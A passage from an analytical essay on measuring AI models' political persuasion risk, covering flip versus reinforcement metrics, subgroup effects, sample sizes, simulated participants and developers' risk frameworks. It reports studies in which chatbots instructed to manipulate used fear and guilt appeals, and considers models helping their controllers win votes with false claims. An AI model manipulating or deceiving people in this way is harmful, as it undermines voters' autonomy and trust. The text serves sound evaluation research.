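Telling the model to manipulate people didn't make it significantly more persuasive on policy. With those instructions, 30.3% of its messages contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% when it had only a goal and an instruction not to deceive. Counting manipulative messages is therefore a poor substitute for measuring changes in people's views. The result also means that much of what the flip measure picks up may be ordinary persuasion.

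Reporting flips and strengthening separately is much better than reporting a single average, but the two results are hard to compare. Someone who moves from 50 to 80 counts as strengthened, even though they are a new supporter. A move from 10 to 45 doesn't count as a flip, even though the person's opposition has nearly disappeared.

Akbulut and colleagues also report odds ratios, which can hide large differences in the number of people affected. Suppose the chatbot doubles both the odds that an opponent flips and the odds that a supporter becomes more certain. If 10% of opponents would have flipped after reading the cards, 18% flip with the chatbot. If 50% of supporters would have become more certain after reading the cards, 67% do with the chatbot. The odds ratio is 2 in both cases, but the chatbot flips 8 more of every 100 opponents and strengthens the views of 17 more of every 100 supporters.

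The petition results have a similar problem. The researchers offered each person a petition that matched their final view, so signatures for the model's side could come from new converts or from existing supporters who had become more willing to act. Reporting signatures by starting view would separate the two groups.

### Two models with the same average effect

Suppose a developer tests two models on people who are evenly divided over a policy. The table shows each model's effects compared with a conversation about another topic.

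| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift toward the model's position | 4 points | 4 points |
| Shift among opponents | 8 points | 0 |
| Shift among supporters | 0 | 8 points |
| Additional opponents who end in support, per 100 | 12 | 0 |
| Change in supporters' likelihood of voting | 0 | 3 points |

A test that reported only the average shift would rate the two models as equally risky. But if everyone talked with Model A before a referendum, support would rise from 50% to 56%. Model A is therefore more likely to help whoever controls it win a vote they would otherwise have lost, perhaps with false claims. Model B persuades nobody to switch sides, but it is more likely to push the two sides further apart and give one side an advantage in turnout.

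An average can also mislead within a group of opponents. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue against people's views and asked them to rate their belief again after every message. They sorted 84 of these conversations into two clusters. People moved about 4 points out of 100 on average in one cluster and about 44 in the other. The average across both was about 23 points, which describes neither cluster well. Their method divides people into clusters whether or not distinct types exist, so this doesn't prove that some people are persuadable and others aren't, but it is still a good reason to publish the full spread of changes.

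### What a fuller test would report

Existing studies have already measured nearly everything a fuller test would need.

| What to report | What it would show | Studies that have measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Effects by starting view | Whether opponents or supporters move | Hackenburg and colleagues; Lin and colleagues |
| Effects by party | Whether people move toward or away from their own party | Aldahoul and colleagues |
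| How many people cross the midpoint | Conversion | Akbulut and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| Likelihood of voting | Mobilization | Lin and colleagues |
| Feelings toward opponents | Affective polarization | Hruschka and Appel; Kim and colleagues |
| Arguments in both directions | Whether the model argues better for one side | Chen and colleagues; Lin and colleagues |
| Results with and without a warning about the source's politics | Whether persuasion survives a partisan reputation | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
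| Accuracy of claims | Whether the model misleads the people it persuades | Hackenburg and colleagues; Lin and colleagues |
| A follow-up survey | How much of the effect lasts | Hackenburg and colleagues; Lin and colleagues |

Lin and colleagues' US election experiment comes closest to covering the whole list, but it had no neutral comparison group and didn't vary what people knew about the chatbot's politics.

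A better design would randomly assign everyone, whatever their initial beliefs, to hear the case for a policy, the case against it, or a conversation about something else. Researchers could then measure reinforcement as well as conversion. When they calculate the share of people who cross the midpoint, they should subtract the share who cross it in the comparison group.

Developers should also test each model with several sets of instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that instructions could increase persuasiveness by up to 27% and further training by up to 51%. GPT-5 had about half the effect with the facts instruction used by Chen and colleagues as with the plain one, so a developer that tested only the facts instruction would have missed about half of the larger effect. OpenAI's framework treats the result of any single test of a dangerous ability as a lower bound, and it makes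 sense to treat persuasion results the same way.

Results from one country or subject may not apply to another. In Akbulut and colleagues' studies, outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the US or Britain in 22 of 24 comparisons. The chatbot was most effective on finance and least effective on health. Testing whether a model treats both parties' requests fairly isn't enough to measure persuasion risk, because an even-handed model could be equally persuasive for whichever side used it.

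### How many participants would it take?

Comparing two groups requires many more people than measuring an average effect. Suppose *N* people take part, half of them hear the argument, and *s* is the standard deviation of their final answers. The uncertainty in the average effect, called its standard error, is:

standard error of the average effect = 2*s* ÷ √*N*

Now divide the same people into two equal groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. Each group's effect is less certain because it rests on half as many people, and subtracting one effect from the other combines the uncertainty in both:

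standard error of the difference = 4*s* ÷ √*N*

The difference is therefore twice as uncertain as the average effect. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself. Detecting a difference half that size takes sixteen times as many.

The table gives the sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting each result at the usual 5% significance level, assuming an average effect of 5 points on a 100-point scale and a standard deviation of 25.

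| What researchers want to detect | Size | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 5 points | 780 |
| Difference between groups, twice the average effect | 10 points | 780 |
| Difference between groups, equal to the average effect | 5 points | 3,140 |
| Difference between groups, half the average effect | 2.5 points | 12,500 |

The second row applies to the invented models, because a model that moves only one group produces a difference between groups twice as large as its average effect. A test large enough to detect the average effect would also detect that difference. Detecting smaller differences requires more participants. With 610 people, as in Google's Gemini 3 Pro test, and the same assumptions, researchers could reliably detect an average effect of about 6 points, but a difference between parties would have to be at least 11 points.

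A study needs even more participants when one of the groups it compares is small. If only one participant in ten is a Republican who supports a higher minimum wage, comparing that group with everyone else takes nearly three times as many people as comparing two equal halves. Researchers can avoid this by recruiting more people from the smaller group. They can also reduce the number of participants needed by adjusting for people's initial answers, as many persuasion studies already do. They should choose the main comparisons in advance, because a search through dozens of groups will usually turn up a few differences by chance.

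A major AI company could afford even the largest sample in the table. At the $2.39 per conversation that Chen, Kalla and colleagues paid on Prolific in 2025, 3,140 participants would cost about $7,500 and 12,500 would cost about $30,000. Testing many models, issues and countries would multiply the cost, and a follow-up survey would add to it. Developers could therefore reserve the largest samples for models that differ substantially from earlier ones.

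### Can simulated participants replace people?

Using a language model to play a voter is cheaper and faster than recruiting a real participant, and it exposes nobody to manipulative messages. Google already uses simulated users to measure how often Gemini attempts manipulation, but it uses people to measure whether those attempts work. Simulated users can give misleading results even about how often a model attempts manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues found that the model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with real ones.

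Simulated users are less reliable for measuring how far people move. Moore and colleagues compared human participants with a language model told only to play one. They also built a more structured simulator that tracks beliefs related to the main claim. For the claim that social media makes people stupid, one related belief might be that short videos reduce attention spans. The simulator splits each message into arguments, identifies which beliefs each argument supports or undermines, updates its belief in the main claim, and then replies.

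Another language model rated how human each set of conversations seemed, from 0 to 100. The real participants' conversations scored 80, the structured simulator's 81 and the simple simulator's 65. The structured simulator's score is encouraging, but a conversation can seem human even if the simulated person doesn't change their mind by the right amount. The simple simulator moved about 8 points toward a deliberately naive persuader, while the structured one moved about 7 points away from it.

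Moore and colleagues found that the choice of simulator changed which leading AI models appeared most persuasive. A developer could therefore get a reassuring result just by choosing a different simulator. Simulated participants may be useful for deciding which models and instructions to test on people. But they are a poor way to compare members of different parties, because an error of a few points in a simulated Republican's response could be as large as the difference researchers want to detect.

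### Is persuasion a severe risk?

Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework. OpenAI has a reasonable argument that safeguards against mass casualties shouldn't compete for attention with every other harm. Persuasion is also slower than a cyberattack, and opponents can respond. OpenAI argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where online content came from.

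But a threshold measured in deaths and dollars of damage is poorly suited to elections. A candidate who wins through mass deception may serve a full term, even if the voters' changed opinions fade within weeks. The harm would be hard to remedy, which is one of OpenAI's own criteria, but it might never reach the threshold. Akbulut and colleagues similarly argue that small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society. They contrast this with the EU's AI Act, which bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

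Google takes a middle position. It recommends the same minimum security for a highly manipulative model as for one that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. But it argues that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and that society could defend itself, so more expensive security isn't justified.

The evidence so far doesn't suggest that current chatbots could cause a disaster on the scale OpenAI has in mind, since their effects on well-known candidates are small and most effects fade. That is a good reason not to treat persuasion like a biological weapon, but it hardly justifies leaving it untested. In April 2026, Google created a lower category for abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm, but it hasn't yet applied the category to manipulation. Such a category would suit persuasion better than either the highest level of concern or none.

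### Should low exposure reduce the risk rating?

Laboratory results exaggerate a model's real-world effect if few people would talk politics with it. Google DeepMind cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) that behaviour in its studies doesn't necessarily predict real-world behaviour. Campaign chatbots have had very low reply rates, and covert persuasion about basic income had little effect over eight weeks.

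Suppose 1 in 100 opponents talks with a model, the model converts 12% of those who do, and 40% of the conversions last until the election. The model then wins over about 5 in every 10,000 opponents. If 1 in 10 talks with it, it wins over about 48. Its effect on the election is ten times as large, even though it is no more persuasive.

Developers can't know before release how many people will have political conversations with a chatbot, and the number could rise quickly if a popular chatbot began raising politics itself. They should publish the effect measured in the laboratory without reducing it to account for expected exposure, and publish a separate estimate of exposure that they update after release.

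OpenAI's preferred monitoring could help with that estimate, since it can detect accounts that use a model to run influence campaigns. But it has no comparison group, so it can't show whether a campaign changed anyone's mind, and it misses models that people download and run themselves. Experiments like the eight-week study by Velez and colleagues can fill part of this gap because they measure how often a political subject comes up in ordinary use and how far people's views move when it does.
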